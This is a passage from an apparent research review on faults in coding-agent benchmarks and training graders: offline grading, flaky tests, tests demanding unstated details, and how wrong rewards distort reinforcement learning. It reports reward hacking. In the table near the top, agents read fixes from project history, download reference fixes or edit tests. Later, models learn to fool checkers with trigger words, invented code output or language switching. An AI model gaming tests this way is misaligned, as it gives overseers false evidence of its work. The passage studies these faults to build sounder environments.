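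Resource limits were one of several faults in the older version. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of that version's 89 tasks. Repairing them raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 percentage points but hardly changed their ranking. Terminal-Bench (2026) attributes the largest gains to tasks that had failed because of drifting dependencies, unsuitable resource limits or unclear specifications, so the 12 points can't be credited to resource limits alone.

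### Graders that need the network

Du and colleagues list six faults they found while developing their training system. In three, the agent took a shortcut, and in the other three the environment gave a reward unrelated to the agent's work.

| Fault | How common before the defence | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reads the fix in the project's history | 4.6–20.5% | Hide the history until grading |
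| Agent downloads the reference fix | 1.9% | Firewall that the agent cannot change |
| Agent edits the tests | 2.4–19.4% | Withhold the tests and undo changes to test files |
| Grader applies the reference fix | 2.5% | Remove the affected tasks and watch for suspicious rewards |
| Grader needs the network | Not measured | Store everything the grader needs in the task image |
| Project only partly built | Not measured | Stop the build at the first error and report a setup failure |

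About 2.5% of the tasks they inspected had a grader that applied the reference fix itself. An agent that changed nothing could then receive the full reward, which is a false positive. If every rollout passes for this reason, the group has no gradient and the task only wastes computing time. Worse, if the agent edited the same lines as the reference fix, the two changes may conflict, and a correct patch could fail while an empty one passes. Submitting an empty patch to the finished grader exposes the fault.

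A grader that downloads packages during the test run depends on servers that may be slow, unavailable or changed, and an open connection also lets the agent look up the solution. Du and colleagues put the packages into the task image because this made the rewards reproducible, although it raised the median grading time in their comparison from 2.7 to 3.8 seconds.

Li and colleagues install packages from a private mirror with fixed versions. For tests that contact a website, they record the site's responses during a run of the reference fix and play them back during training. The recording works only if a patch sends the same requests as the reference fix. If a request doesn't match, they report an error and exclude the task.

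Offline package stores can similarly cause correct patches to fail. A project in the Go programming language lists the external modules it uses and their versions. To grade without a network, a builder can apply the reference fix, download the modules it needs and store them in a cache. The reference fix will then always build, but a correct patch that uses a module version missing from the cache fails to build and scores 0.

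### Testing offline graders on accepted patches

Ding and colleagues tested how often offline grading rejects good patches. They preregistered the study, fixing the hypotheses, code and analysis before collecting the main data. The patches came from published agent runs on SWE-bench Pro, which has harder and longer tasks than SWE-bench, and the official grader had accepted all of them. They hypothesized that the grader's offline option would reject at least 3% of these patches.

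Each patch ran three times in each of three settings. The first provided every module the patch required, as a grader with network access would. The second used only the shipped task image, with the network off. The third also had the network off, but added the modules the patch required to the image. A patch counted as wrongly rejected if it failed all three runs in the second setting, with a network error in the log, and passed all three in the third.

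Of 312 patches from 120 tasks, 281 could be evaluated, and none was wrongly rejected. But the three settings differed only for Go tasks, so only 59 of the evaluated patches, from 25 tasks, could show whether the settings had any effect.

If the patches were independent, zero rejections among 59 puts the upper limit on the true rejection rate at 4.95%, with 95% confidence. At a rate of $p$, the probability of seeing no rejection is $(1-p)^{59}$, which falls to 5% at $p$ = 4.95%. Ruling out a rate of 3% with the same confidence would take 99 patches without a rejection.

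The upper limit of 4.95% for patches may be too low, since several patches came from the same task and probably succeed or fail together. The upper limit is 11.3% if we count tasks instead. Another 13 Go patches could not be evaluated, and if all of them were rejections, the limit for patches would rise to 27.2%.

A flaky crash made an extension to 63 more Go tasks inconclusive. On one task, the reference fix failed one of its three runs even with all modules available, which broke a rule of the preregistered plan. Accepted patches on two different tasks each crashed in the same way in one of three offline runs. The crash therefore also happens outside offline grading, but the study could not establish whether the offline setting made it more frequent.

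The cache built from the reference fix did worse. Ding and colleagues tested it on 11 Go tasks, chosen because their reference fix changes the list of modules. With the network off, the reference fix failed on 8 of them without the cache and passed on all 11 with it, so the usual admission check would have approved this grader. Yet 6 of 15 accepted patches, from four different models, failed with the cache. All six passed once their own modules were available. In one task, patches from three models each added a version of a common library that the reference fix did not use.

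Because these tasks were chosen for their risk, the figure of 6 out of 15 cannot be used to estimate how common the problem is in a whole collection. The result does show that a grader can pass the reference fix every time and still reject correct work. Replaying patches that an earlier grader accepted would reveal this problem without new human labels.

The study also found possible false negatives, which it was not designed to measure. As a control, it included 112 patches that the official grader had rejected, and nine of them passed every run in every setting. Ding and colleagues did not determine why. If a temporary fault caused the original rejections, those patches should have been rewarded.

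### Re-running old verdicts on new machines

In a second study, Ding and colleagues examined whether unstable tests could change which agent looks best. They re-ran 1,929 recorded evaluations from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that repeatedly modifies its own code and selects among the resulting versions by their test scores. Each evaluation was a saved patch for one task. They ran each patch three times with four processor cores and three times with a quarter of one core.

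Only two of the 1,929 evaluations, both of the same task, gave mixed results with four cores. They were also the only ones whose majority verdict changed with less processing power. Anthropic's 6-point gap is not directly comparable, because its agents worked under the resource limits for the whole attempt. Here the patches were already finished, so a shortage could affect only the tests.

Most of the variation in benchmark scores between runs probably comes from agents writing different patches rather than from unstable tests. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (*On Randomness in Agentic Evals*) collected 60,000 rollouts on SWE-bench Verified and found that single-run scores vary by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. When the same patches were tested again on tasks from that benchmark, almost none of the verdicts changed.

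Comparing the new verdicts with the recorded ones revealed more differences. In 23 evaluations, all six new runs disagreed with the original result:

- Seven followed a change in the list of required tests.
- Nine involved tests that load a web page, which the isolated containers could not reach.
- Seven concerned one task from the web framework Django, and had no known cause.

Repeating a test on one machine is not enough to show that it is stable, because the result can depend on the machine. In the Django task, the seven patches passed all 42 runs on the first machine. When a co-author repeated the experiment on a second machine, they failed all 42 with database errors.

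Replacing the original images with rebuilt ones on the second machine also changed 16 of the 1,929 majority verdicts (0.83%). Eight of these verdicts were for patches to the astronomy library Astropy that failed every run in the old images and passed every run in the new ones. The two sets of images had different versions of the test tool, but the study did not establish that this was the cause.

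None of these changes affected which version of the agent came first. The best version had solved 100 of 200 tasks and the runner-up 87, so at least 13 verdicts would have had to change in the runner-up's favor.

### Why low error rates can still matter in training

A few wrong verdicts may have little effect on a ranking, because it adds up results over many tasks, but in training each reward directly affects the advantages in its group. Li and colleagues used 24,000 rollouts. In a run of that size, a rate of 0.83% would mean that about 200 rewards depend on which image the grader used.

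An unstable test can also create a gradient from a group that would otherwise have had no effect on the policy. Suppose all eight rollouts in a group are correct and one test fails 5% of the time. The probability that at least one rollout is rejected is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. If some but not all are rejected, the gradient makes a correct solution less likely, even though it is no worse than those that passed.

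Something similar happens if the rollouts of one group run on different machines. With the Django task, four correct patches would pass on one machine and four other correct patches would fail on another. The update would favour whatever the passing patches happened to have in common.

A dependency cache causes a more consistent error. Each time the task comes up, correct patches fail if their modules differ from those in the reference fix. Over many updates, the policy could learn to prefer the versions in the cache. Averaging over more rollouts would not remove this bias.

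The re-execution studies also ran under milder conditions than training. They ran at most 24 containers at once, compared with 128 in the training runs of Yuan and colleagues. The study of offline grading included only tasks that at least one agent had already solved, so it left out tasks whose tests reject every solution. The Darwin Gödel Machine records came from only three projects.

Li and colleagues directly tested how instability affects training. Their method returns to a point in the middle of a rollout, tries a different action and compares the final rewards. When they replaced the output of 5% of the replayed steps with output recorded in other runs, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified fell from 36.2% to 35.6%. With 10% replaced, it fell to 34.8%.

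Each figure comes from a single training run, and the main results varied by 0.6 to 0.8 points between runs, so only the larger drop stands out from that variation. The experiment suggests that a moderate amount of random noise slows learning without stopping it. But the noise was roughly balanced between helping and hurting, so the result can't be applied to a fault that rejects the same correct solution every time.

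## Tests that ask for something the task does not say

A mis-specified test doesn't match the text that the agent received. The software is installed and the reference fix passes, but the test rejects another correct fix on every machine and in every run, so reruns and better containers don't help.

### Why tests from a pull request fit one fix

The mismatch arises because the task statement comes from the initial problem report, while the tests are added with the finished fix. In an open-source project, a user reports a problem, and the maintainers discuss it and settle questions that the report left open. A developer then writes a fix, reviewers ask for changes, and the tests go in with the final version. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, notes that people write issues and pull requests to work with each other, often through long exchanges.

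The tests are regression tests, so they only have to protect that final version. An easy way to write one is to run the fixed code, copy its output into the test and require an exact match. The project has only one implementation, so it doesn't matter to the project if the test would reject others. If a developer later rewords an error message, they can take a minute to edit the test in the same pull request. An agent in training can't do that, so a strict test can make it lose the whole reward.

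Some pull requests also do more than their issue describes. *PAIChecker* (Wang, Xu and He, 2026) examined the project records behind all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a selection from SWE-bench that OpenAI released in 2024 after three engineers had reviewed each candidate. In 12 tasks, the pull request resolved several issues, but the task statement covers only one of them. In 12 tasks, the person who reported the problem supplied missing details later in the discussion. In six, the pull request addressed a new problem raised in the discussion.

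### Four kinds of hidden demand

In their audit of SWE-Gym, Zhang and colleagues distinguish four kinds of unstated test requirement: interfaces that the task statement doesn't specify, exact strings, arbitrary design choices, and behaviour beyond the issue. About half of the tasks they judged faulty involved behaviour beyond the issue. Each of the other three kinds appeared in about a fifth, and some tasks had more than one kind.

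The DVC task mentioned earlier, dvc-3490, has an interface problem because its test relies on a private method and a private flag. Python programmers mark a name as private with a leading underscore to warn that it may change without notice, and a user who files an issue has no reason to know such a name.

Tests can also require a public name that the task doesn't give. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The issue is a request for class diagrams that show the types written in the code. The tests import `get_annotation`, a function that the reference fix added and the issue doesn't mention. The test file can't load without a function of that name, so a working solution that lacks one fails. Neither SWE-bench's filter for import errors nor the engineers who reviewed the task for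 SWE-bench Verified removed it.

An interface also includes how a function delivers its result. In a task from the Azure Linux agent, a Microsoft program for virtual machines, the help text leaves out an option. Liu and colleagues report a patch that made the program print the option in its help text, but the patch scored 0 because the test requires the function to return the text as a string.

Exact wording is the easiest kind of unstated requirement to recognise. In an Astropy task, the error must tell users which required columns are missing, but the test accepts only the developers' sentence. An issue in moto, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services for testing programs, reports that removing a nonexistent permission raises no error, although the real service raises a ResourceNotFoundException. The test also requires the message "No policy is associated with the given resource.",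 which the issue doesn't mention. The model that Zhang and colleagues used failed this task in all eight attempts. After they added the message to the task statement, it succeeded in seven of eight.

Arbitrary design choices are harder to spot because the required behaviour may look natural to anyone who has seen the fix. In Django, a form widget for choosing dates crashed when it received a very large number. The issue asks only for the crash to stop, but the test requires the widget to return the string "0-0-0". Aggarwal and Hu (2026) point out in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* that a fix could instead return the submitted values, as the widget already does for other invalid dates. That would also stop the crash, but it would fail the test.

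*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the vulnerability scanner vuls. The instruction tells the agent to fall back on the name of an application's directory. Two agents did so and reported "Sample.app". The test expects "Sample", because the reference fix removes the ".app" ending, a step the instruction does not mention.

OpenAI's example of tests that check behaviour beyond the issue involves a function in the algebra library SymPy that solves equations of the form $x^n \equiv a \pmod p$. The issue reports that the function misses the root 0 when $a$ is divisible by $p$. For instance, it doesn't return $x = 0$ for $x^5 \equiv 17^2 \pmod{17}$. The pull request that fixed this also resolved two other issues and extended the function to moduli that are not prime. The tests cover all three issues, but the task statement describes only the missing root. OpenAI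 found that models often fixed the missing root correctly and then failed the tests for the other two issues.

### What an agent could have inferred

An unstated requirement is not always a hidden one. Aggarwal and Hu draw the line with a thought experiment. Several competent developers work in the repository, have read the statement, and have seen neither the tests nor the original fix. If each writes a correct fix, would every one of those fixes pass? The answer is a score from 1 to 4:

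1. The tests check the behaviour that the statement describes.
2. The tests add only what a careful reader would infer, such as a standard type of error, an existing pattern in the code, or the same function on related inputs.
3. The tests accept only one of several valid results, such as an exact message or a particular order.
4. The tests check how the developer wrote the fix, for example by calling a private method.

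Scores of 3 and 4 count as faults. The border between 2 and 3 is not sharp, even in the study's instructions to its judges. In one example from the instructions, the reported issue is that a function rounds 2.5 to 2 instead of 3, and a test that requires −2.5 to become −3 counts as a fair inference. But the issue is also consistent with the common rule of rounding halves upwards, under which −2.5 becomes −2.

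Existing code in the repository often shows whether such a test is fair. If every similar function in a project raises a ValueError for bad input, a test can fairly expect the new one to do the same. Aggarwal and Hu's judges saw only the task statement and the tests, so they could miss such a convention. Zhang and colleagues gave their judges the code that the reference fix edits, similar code elsewhere in the project, and a list showing which names in the tests already existed in the repository. The agents in OpenAI's July audit could search the whole repository and run its tests.

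This judgement can go wrong even with this evidence. Two of the study's authors, who did not know the audit's verdicts, reviewed 45 assertions (single checks within a test) that the audit had flagged. They agreed that neither the task statement nor the repository specified what the assertion required in 33 cases. At least one of them thought the requirement was specified in the other 12. They also reviewed 30 assertions from tasks that the audit had kept. One reviewer found three whose requirements were not specified, and the other found one.

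A test can also require something unstated without doing much harm. Aggarwal and Hu had used four tasks as examples of sound ones, but their tests turned out to require unstated details, such as an exact error message or a fixed order. Almost all of the 30 best agents on the leaderboard still passed, because they made the choices the tests checked for.

### How common these tests are

Published estimates run from under a tenth of tasks to well over half.

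| Count | Tasks | Who judged | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2026 | 138 from SWE-bench Verified that models often failed | At least six engineers per task | A serious flaw in the tests or the description | 59.4% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | All 500 from SWE-bench Verified | Two language models, without the repository | Some reasonable correct fix would fail | 23% |
| Wang and colleagues | The same 500 | Researchers with the project records | Extra scope, details added later, exact wording | At most 8% |
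| OpenAI, July 2026 | 731 from SWE-bench Pro | Agents with a researcher, and separately five engineers per task | Any serious fault, including weak tests | 27.4% and 34.1% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | The same 731 | Two language models, without the repository | Some reasonable correct fix would fail | 35% |
| Dan and colleagues | The same 731 | 23 engineers, after automated audits | An unstated requirement as the main fault | 19% |
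| Zhang and colleagues | 2,001 from SWE-Gym | Two families of language models, which ran alternative fixes | A test rejects a reasonable fix | 55% |
| Liu and colleagues | 17,861 from three training collections | One language model, which ran alternative fixes | The issue lacks a requirement, or the tests are too strict | 24.5% |

For its February audit, OpenAI picked the 138 tasks that o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs. Tests that reject correct work make a task look hard, so this selection overrepresents faulty tasks. OpenAI found problems in 82 of them: 35.5% of the 138 had tests that enforce particular implementation details, 18.8% had tests for functionality the description leaves out, and 5.1% had other problems. If the 362 tasks that OpenAI did not audit were all sound, the rate for the whole benchmark would be about 16%. Aggarwal and Hu found a rate of 23% among all 500 tasks,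 which suggests that some of those 362 are faulty too.

Earlier screening also affects how often tests demand more than the issue states. Wang and colleagues applied the same categories to SWE-bench Verified, which engineers had already screened, and SWE-Gym, which had only had the usual execution check. The three categories that describe such demands cover at most 41 of the 500 Verified tasks, or 8%. In SWE-Gym, annotators marked 726 of 1,875 tasks, or 39%, which is almost five times the rate in Verified.

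The figure for SWE-bench Verified is low partly because Wang and colleagues call an issue incomplete only if a maintainer asked for missing information or agreed to change the request. Their categories include exact wording, but none covers a test that calls a function the issue does not name, so a case like `get_annotation` can be left out of the count.

Zhang and colleagues instead required a witness patch, an alternative fix that follows the task statement but fails the tests when run. One such patch is enough to count a task, even if few agents would write anything like it. The figure of 55%, or 1,091 tasks, is therefore the share of tasks whose tests can reject a correct fix, and many of these tasks still reward other correct fixes. Counting only the 963 tasks on which both model families upheld the verdict would give 48%.

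Liu and colleagues had a model check first whether the reference fix resolves the issue, then whether the tests grade what the issue asks for, and finally whether the issue states everything the tests demand. A task that failed one check did not go on to the next. The 1,233 issues they rewrote as underspecified, 6.9% of the 17,861 tasks, therefore include only cases that passed the first two checks. The model had already rejected another 3,143 tasks, or 17.6%, because their tests required details of the reference fix. Together, the two groups make up 24.5% of the tasks.

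The combined rate was 17% in R2E-Gym, 23% in Scale-SWE and 32% in SWE-rebench V2. An agent writes Scale-SWE's task statements from the tests, which should make the two agree, but the model still flagged the tests as too strict in 18% of Scale-SWE tasks.

The audits of SWE-bench Pro by OpenAI and by Dan and colleagues also count different things. In July, OpenAI ran an automatic filter that flagged 286 of the 731 tasks, then reviewed only those in depth. The agents and a researcher judged 200 tasks broken, and the engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI summarises this as about 30% of all tasks. Its count of broken tasks includes those with tests so weak that incomplete fixes pass. Weak tests were the main problem in 4.1% of all tasks according to the agents and 9.4% according to the engineers. Without these tasks, the two totals are close, at about 23% and 25%.

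Dan and colleagues revised SWE-bench Pro and repaired or removed 480 of its 731 tasks, 141 of them mainly because of an unstated requirement. They counted each task under a single defect, so the 141 may leave out tasks that had both an unstated requirement and another defect, such as a broken grading script. These rates are notable because SWE-bench Pro supplements every issue with human-written requirements and a description of new interfaces to clarify the task.

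Engineers were more willing than OpenAI's agents to call a task broken, so automated auditing alone does not explain the high counts. The choice of model does affect the result. When Aggarwal and Hu tested GPT-6.1 Sol on its own, it flagged 18% of the tasks known to be sound. When they counted only tasks that Claude Opus 5.5 also flagged, this fell to 4%, and the pair still caught 89% of the tasks known to be faulty. Correcting for both error rates would put their estimate of the share of faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified at about 22%, but the error rates come from clear-cut examples, and borderline tasks are probably harder to judge.

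The human check in SWE-Gym suggests a larger correction. If only 33 of every 45 flagged assertions really check something the task leaves open, the 55% rate would fall to about 40%, though this figure is rough because the sample is small. Developers who train on collections that haven't been screened for this fault should probably expect a quarter to a half of the tasks to contain a test that can reject a correct fix.

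### Shouldn't a good engineer infer the rest?

A defender of these tests could reply that users rarely give engineers a complete specification. Part of the job is to study the surrounding code, notice when a bug reaches beyond the reported case, and fix all of it. An agent trained only on fully specified tasks might learn to do no more than the text says.

Some of the disputed tasks support this view. Cookiecutter, a tool that creates projects from templates, has an option to overwrite an existing directory. According to the issue, when this option is used, Cookiecutter deletes all the files if a hook (a script that runs while the project is being created) fails. Two of the three tests check that the files also survive a different failure, an undefined variable in the template, so a patch that protects the files only when a hook fails passes one test and scores 0. A careful engineer would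 probably ask whether other failures delete the files too, though Liu and colleagues treat the issue as underspecified.

The two model families in Zhang and colleagues' study gave different answers on another task. The issue describes a conversion function in the medical-imaging library MONAI that adds a dimension to arrays that have none. It also gives the underlying cause, with a plain integer as an example, and the test calls the function on an integer. One family's answer was that the issue concerns only arrays, while the other's was that a fix which leaves integers wrong doesn't address the cause given in the issue. The second reading seems better because the issue includes the integer example.

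In both tasks, the agent has evidence that leads towards the required behaviour. There is no such evidence for `get_annotation`, because reading can't reveal the name of a function that doesn't exist yet. In the Django task, the repository is misleading, because an agent that follows the widget's existing treatment of invalid dates fails, while one that departs from it may pass. The agents in the vuls task failed because they followed the instruction.

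The comparison with engineers also leaves out most of what engineers can do, such as asking questions. In one SymPy task, a maintainer asked the person who reported the bug for code that reproduced it. The reply contained key information that the task statement lacks, so whoever wrote the reference fix could use it and the agent cannot. An engineer with access to Amazon's service could trigger the error in the moto task and read the message it returns. If a fix fails a project's test because of the wording of one sentence, the engineer can read the failure and correct the sentence in a minute.

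Dan and colleagues used a check that comes closer to fair working conditions. Their rule is that the instruction must state any behaviour a hidden test checks, but not how the reference fix achieves it. After engineers edited an instruction, another engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference fix implemented the edited version, and the edit went into the benchmark only if that implementation passed the tests. This shows that a person can pass the tests by working from the revised instruction, but not how many engineers would have worked out the missing requirement from the original.

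The objection therefore applies mainly to behaviour just beyond the reported case, and much less to private names and exact messages. Accepting it could remove a fair number of tasks from the counts, since about half of the faulty tasks in SWE-Gym involve behaviour beyond the issue. But that group also includes tests for entirely separate issues, as in the SymPy task with three issues, and these can't be inferred from the task statement.

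Agents sometimes pass these tests, but not necessarily by inferring the missing requirement from the task statement. The tests for one Django task require a new parameter named `edit_only`, which the statement doesn't explicitly ask for. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, while reasoning about the task, recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. The model solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible.

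## What a wrong reward does to the policy update

A missing package, an unstable test or a hidden requirement can give a correct patch a reward of 0. The harm depends on the other rewards in the group and, over a whole training run, also on whether the errors follow a pattern the policy can learn.

### One group with wrong rewards

Suppose the policy attempts a task eight times and writes four correct patches and four wrong ones. If the tests grade all eight accurately, the mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5. Each correct patch gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong one gets −1.

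Suppose the tests require an exact error message that only two of the correct patches contain. The rewards are then the same as in the earlier example with two passing patches, so the two that pass get an advantage of +1.73 and the other six get −0.58. The two rejected correct patches get the same advantage as the wrong ones.

The table shows what other errors do to the same eight patches.

| What the tests do | Correct, rewarded | Correct, rejected | Wrong, rejected | Wrong, rewarded |
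|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade everything correctly | +1 | – | −1 | – |
| Reject two correct patches | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | – |
| Reject all four correct patches | – | 0 | 0 | – |
| Accept one wrong patch | +0.77 | – | −1.29 | +0.77 |
| Reject all four correct patches and accept one wrong one | – | −0.38 | −0.38 | +2.65 |

If the tests reject every patch, the only loss is the computing time for eight rollouts. If they accept one wrong patch, the update reinforces it as strongly as the four correct ones. The last row is the worst case because the update reinforces only a mistake, and that mistake has the largest advantage in the table.

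When the tests reject two of the four correct patches, the update still favours correct work on average. The correct patches have a mean advantage of +0.58, and the wrong ones have a mean of −0.58. The gap between the two means is 1.15, compared with 2 if the rewards were correct.

### Random errors and Youden's index

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, calculated this gap for random errors in general. In their model, the tests accept every correct solution with the same probability, the true-positive rate (TPR), and every wrong one with the same probability, the false-positive rate (FPR). The difference between the two rates is known as Youden's index:

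$$J = \mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}$$

Perfect tests have $J = 1$. Tests that accept correct and wrong solutions equally often have $J = 0$, and tests that accept wrong solutions more often than correct ones have a negative $J$.

Let $p$ be the probability that the policy writes a wrong solution. The mean reward is then

$$q = (1-p)\,\mathrm{TPR} + p\,\mathrm{FPR} = \mathrm{TPR} - pJ$$

Because each reward is either 0 or 1, its standard deviation is $\sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$. A correct solution earns TPR on average, so its average advantage is $(\mathrm{TPR} - q)/\sigma = pJ/\sigma$. A wrong one earns FPR on average, which gives $(\mathrm{FPR} - q)/\sigma = -(1-p)J/\sigma$. Subtracting the second from the first gives

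$$\text{advantage gap} = \frac{J}{\sigma}$$

In the group with two rejected correct patches, TPR is 0.5 and FPR is 0, so $J$ is 0.5. The mean reward is 0.25, so $\sigma$ is 0.433 and the gap is 0.5 / 0.433 = 1.15, as before.

Rad and colleagues then derive how $p$ changes during training. In the simplest case, with one kind of correct solution and one kind of wrong one, and with learning rate $\eta$,

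$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,\bigl[p(1-p)\bigr]^2$$

Every term on the right except $J$ is positive as long as the policy sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, so the sign of $J$ determines the direction of change. If $J$ is positive, wrong solutions become rarer and the policy learns. If $J$ is 0, the policy only drifts by chance. If $J$ is negative, wrong solutions come to dominate and performance collapses.

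For example, suppose half of the policy's patches are correct, and the tests accept 60% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones. Then $J$ = 0.5, the mean reward is 0.35, $\sigma$ = 0.477 and the gap is 1.05, so the policy learns about half as fast as it would with perfect tests. If the tests instead accept 30% of the correct patches and 40% of the wrong ones, $J$ is −0.1 and the gap is −0.21, so the policy gets worse. The mean reward and $\sigma$ are the same in both cases, so a developer can't tell them apart from the pass rate alone.

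Rad and colleagues tested the prediction on short Python problems with a 3-billion-parameter model that initially solved about 12.8% of the validation problems. They graded each solution with the problem's tests, then changed some verdicts at random. Each figure is an average over five runs.

| $J$ | Correct solutions rejected | Wrong solutions accepted | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
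| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 10% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.2% |

The boundary is where the theory predicts. The experiment doesn't confirm the title's other claim, that noise changes the speed of learning but not its final result, because training stopped after 1,410 steps, before the noisy runs had caught up.

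Many training recipes also add a KL penalty, which pulls the policy towards its starting model. The theory of Rad and colleagues then predicts that the policy settles where the effect of the rewards balances the penalty. A lower $J$ moves that point closer to the starting model, and longer training doesn't move it back.

False positives did more damage than false negatives at the same $J$, and the formula suggests why. For a policy that is right 12.8% of the time, the gap is 1.56 if the tests reject 70% of correct solutions, but 0.68 if they accept 70% of wrong ones. The difference is smaller in real groups of eight, because under heavy false negatives most groups contain no reward. For a policy that is mostly right, false negatives give the smaller gap, so false positives are not always more harmful, even in this model.

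### Errors that follow a pattern

Random errors have no pattern for the policy to learn. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) studied systematic errors, which depend on the question and the answer as well as on whether the answer is correct. A policy can learn to avoid these errors when they lower its reward, or to trigger them when they raise it.

All of the experiments used arithmetic tasks, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The right answer is always known, so the researchers could add an error to the checker and still measure true accuracy throughout. The table gives the share of new questions that each of two small models answered correctly after 500 training steps.

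| Error added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects half of the correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts half of the wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a certain formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that lack this mark | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
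| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning. The models dropped the formatting that lowered their reward and then improved as usual. They improved even when the checker rejected every correct answer in English, because Qwen switched to Chinese and OLMo inserted repeated English words that caused the language detector to misclassify its answers. Some results look worse than a delay, though, since OLMo was still about nine points short when the checker required the mark.

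False positives that the models could learn to trigger did lasting damage. When the trigger was "Certainly", the models opened with that word and still worked through most sums properly. But once nearly every answer earned the reward, the groups of answers gave no gradient and learning plateaued. When the trigger was "python", the models wrote what looked like Python code and made up its output, so accuracy collapsed.

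Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by conditional advantage, their term for the average advantage that answers containing the pattern would get from a perfect checker. It is positive if the pattern tends to go with correct answers, and training then usually plateaus. A pattern that goes with wrong answers leads to collapse if it is common at the start, but tends to disappear during training if it is rare.

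The checker's initial error rate is a poor predictor of how well the trained model performs. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer errors at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, but the models trained with it ended up worse. This is consistent with the formula of Rad and colleagues because, as the policy learns to trigger the error, the false-positive rate rises towards 1 and $J$ falls towards 0. A value of $J$ measured before training therefore soon goes out of date.

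### Why reports of noise tolerance conflict

Some researchers have concluded that reinforcement learning tolerates a great deal of reward noise, and others that such noise is destructive. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of wrong rewards, mostly in mathematics, and found that differences in the kind of error explain most of the disagreement.

Training tolerated random reward errors in an experiment by Lv and colleagues, who flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions in a mathematics training set. The model still reached 72.0% on a standard test, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Zhu and Kang instead replaced the right answers with mistakes that the model itself tended to make, which consistently pushed the policy towards those mistakes. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answers grew.

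The harm from a reward error also depends on whether it affects a whole group or a single rollout. When Plesner and colleagues flipped all the rewards in up to 15% of groups, performance stayed within two points of the clean run. Flipping only 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. A likely reason is that if a group's rewards are all equal, flipping all of them keeps them equal, while flipping just one creates a gradient where there should be none. Unstable tests and crashed containers usually affect individual rollouts, which is the more harmful pattern.

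Other differences come from the training setup and the model. El Mansouri and colleagues measured losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points from randomly flipping rewards, but they trained for a fixed time with a KL penalty and without clipping. Clipping is a standard limit on how far one update can move the policy, and restoring it recovered about six points. When Lv and colleagues flipped 30% of the rewards, one Llama model collapsed, although $J$ was 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

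A model's score can rise during training even when the rewards are wrong. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi discuss, a Qwen mathematics model gained 21.4 points from random rewards and 29.1 from correct ones. Researchers still disagree about why random rewards helped, and the gain from them did not carry over to other model families. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, so the apparent tolerance of wrong rewards may be partly specific to Qwen models.

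Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a policy can find and reproduce an error matters more than how often the error occurs. Their search, which ended in September 2026, found no study that trained agents while examining errors in this kind of test. The SWE-Gym study by Zhang and colleagues appeared in November, after the search ended.

### Where environment and test faults fit

The faults described so far differ in how closely they match the random model.

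| Fault | What decides the wrong reward | Likely effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Container crash or network outage | Mostly chance | Slower learning |
| Flaky test | Mostly chance, but only on tasks with such a test | Slower learning |
| Package missing from the image, so a required test always fails | The task | No gradient from that task |
| Hidden demand in a test | A detail of the patch, such as a name or a sentence | Preference for patches with that detail |
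| Weak or missing tests | Which behaviour the tests leave unchecked | Plateau or collapse if the policy learns to exploit the gap |

A random crash is the mildest case. If it sets the reward to 0 with probability $c$ regardless of the patch, it multiplies both acceptance rates, and therefore $J$, by $1-c$. If the tests were otherwise perfect and $c$ were 7.1%, the highest failure rate that Du and colleagues measured, $J$ would be about 0.93.

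The agent's own commands can cause real crashes, so these crashes are not entirely random. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) makes this point about agents that write code to operate simulated apps. The policy can cause every kind of failure that the infrastructure can. An agent that runs the full test suite before submitting is more likely to hit a time limit than one that checks nothing. If timeouts score 0, the policy could learn to test less.

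The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (KwaiKAT Team, 2026) describes how such faults affected a large training run for coding agents. The reward rose slowly and training often crashed. The team first blamed the algorithm and spent considerable effort tuning it. An audit then found that about 16% of early rollouts contained at least one sandbox failure. Timeouts invalidated 6–7% of rollouts, and wrongly set environment variables corrupted the test results of another 6–7%, in effect flipping their rewards. In the worst cases, a single fault left the agent with empty command output for about 40 steps. After repairs, the overall error rate fell below 2%, and training collapses became about a tenth as frequent.

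Random errors alone would not explain those collapses. If 7% of rewards flip at random in both directions, $J$ is still 0.86, which should slow learning only a little. The flips may have been concentrated in tasks whose test programs read the affected variables, in which case $J$ could be negative for some tasks even though the average flip rate was 7%. The team also improved other parts of its training system, so its account is not a controlled comparison.

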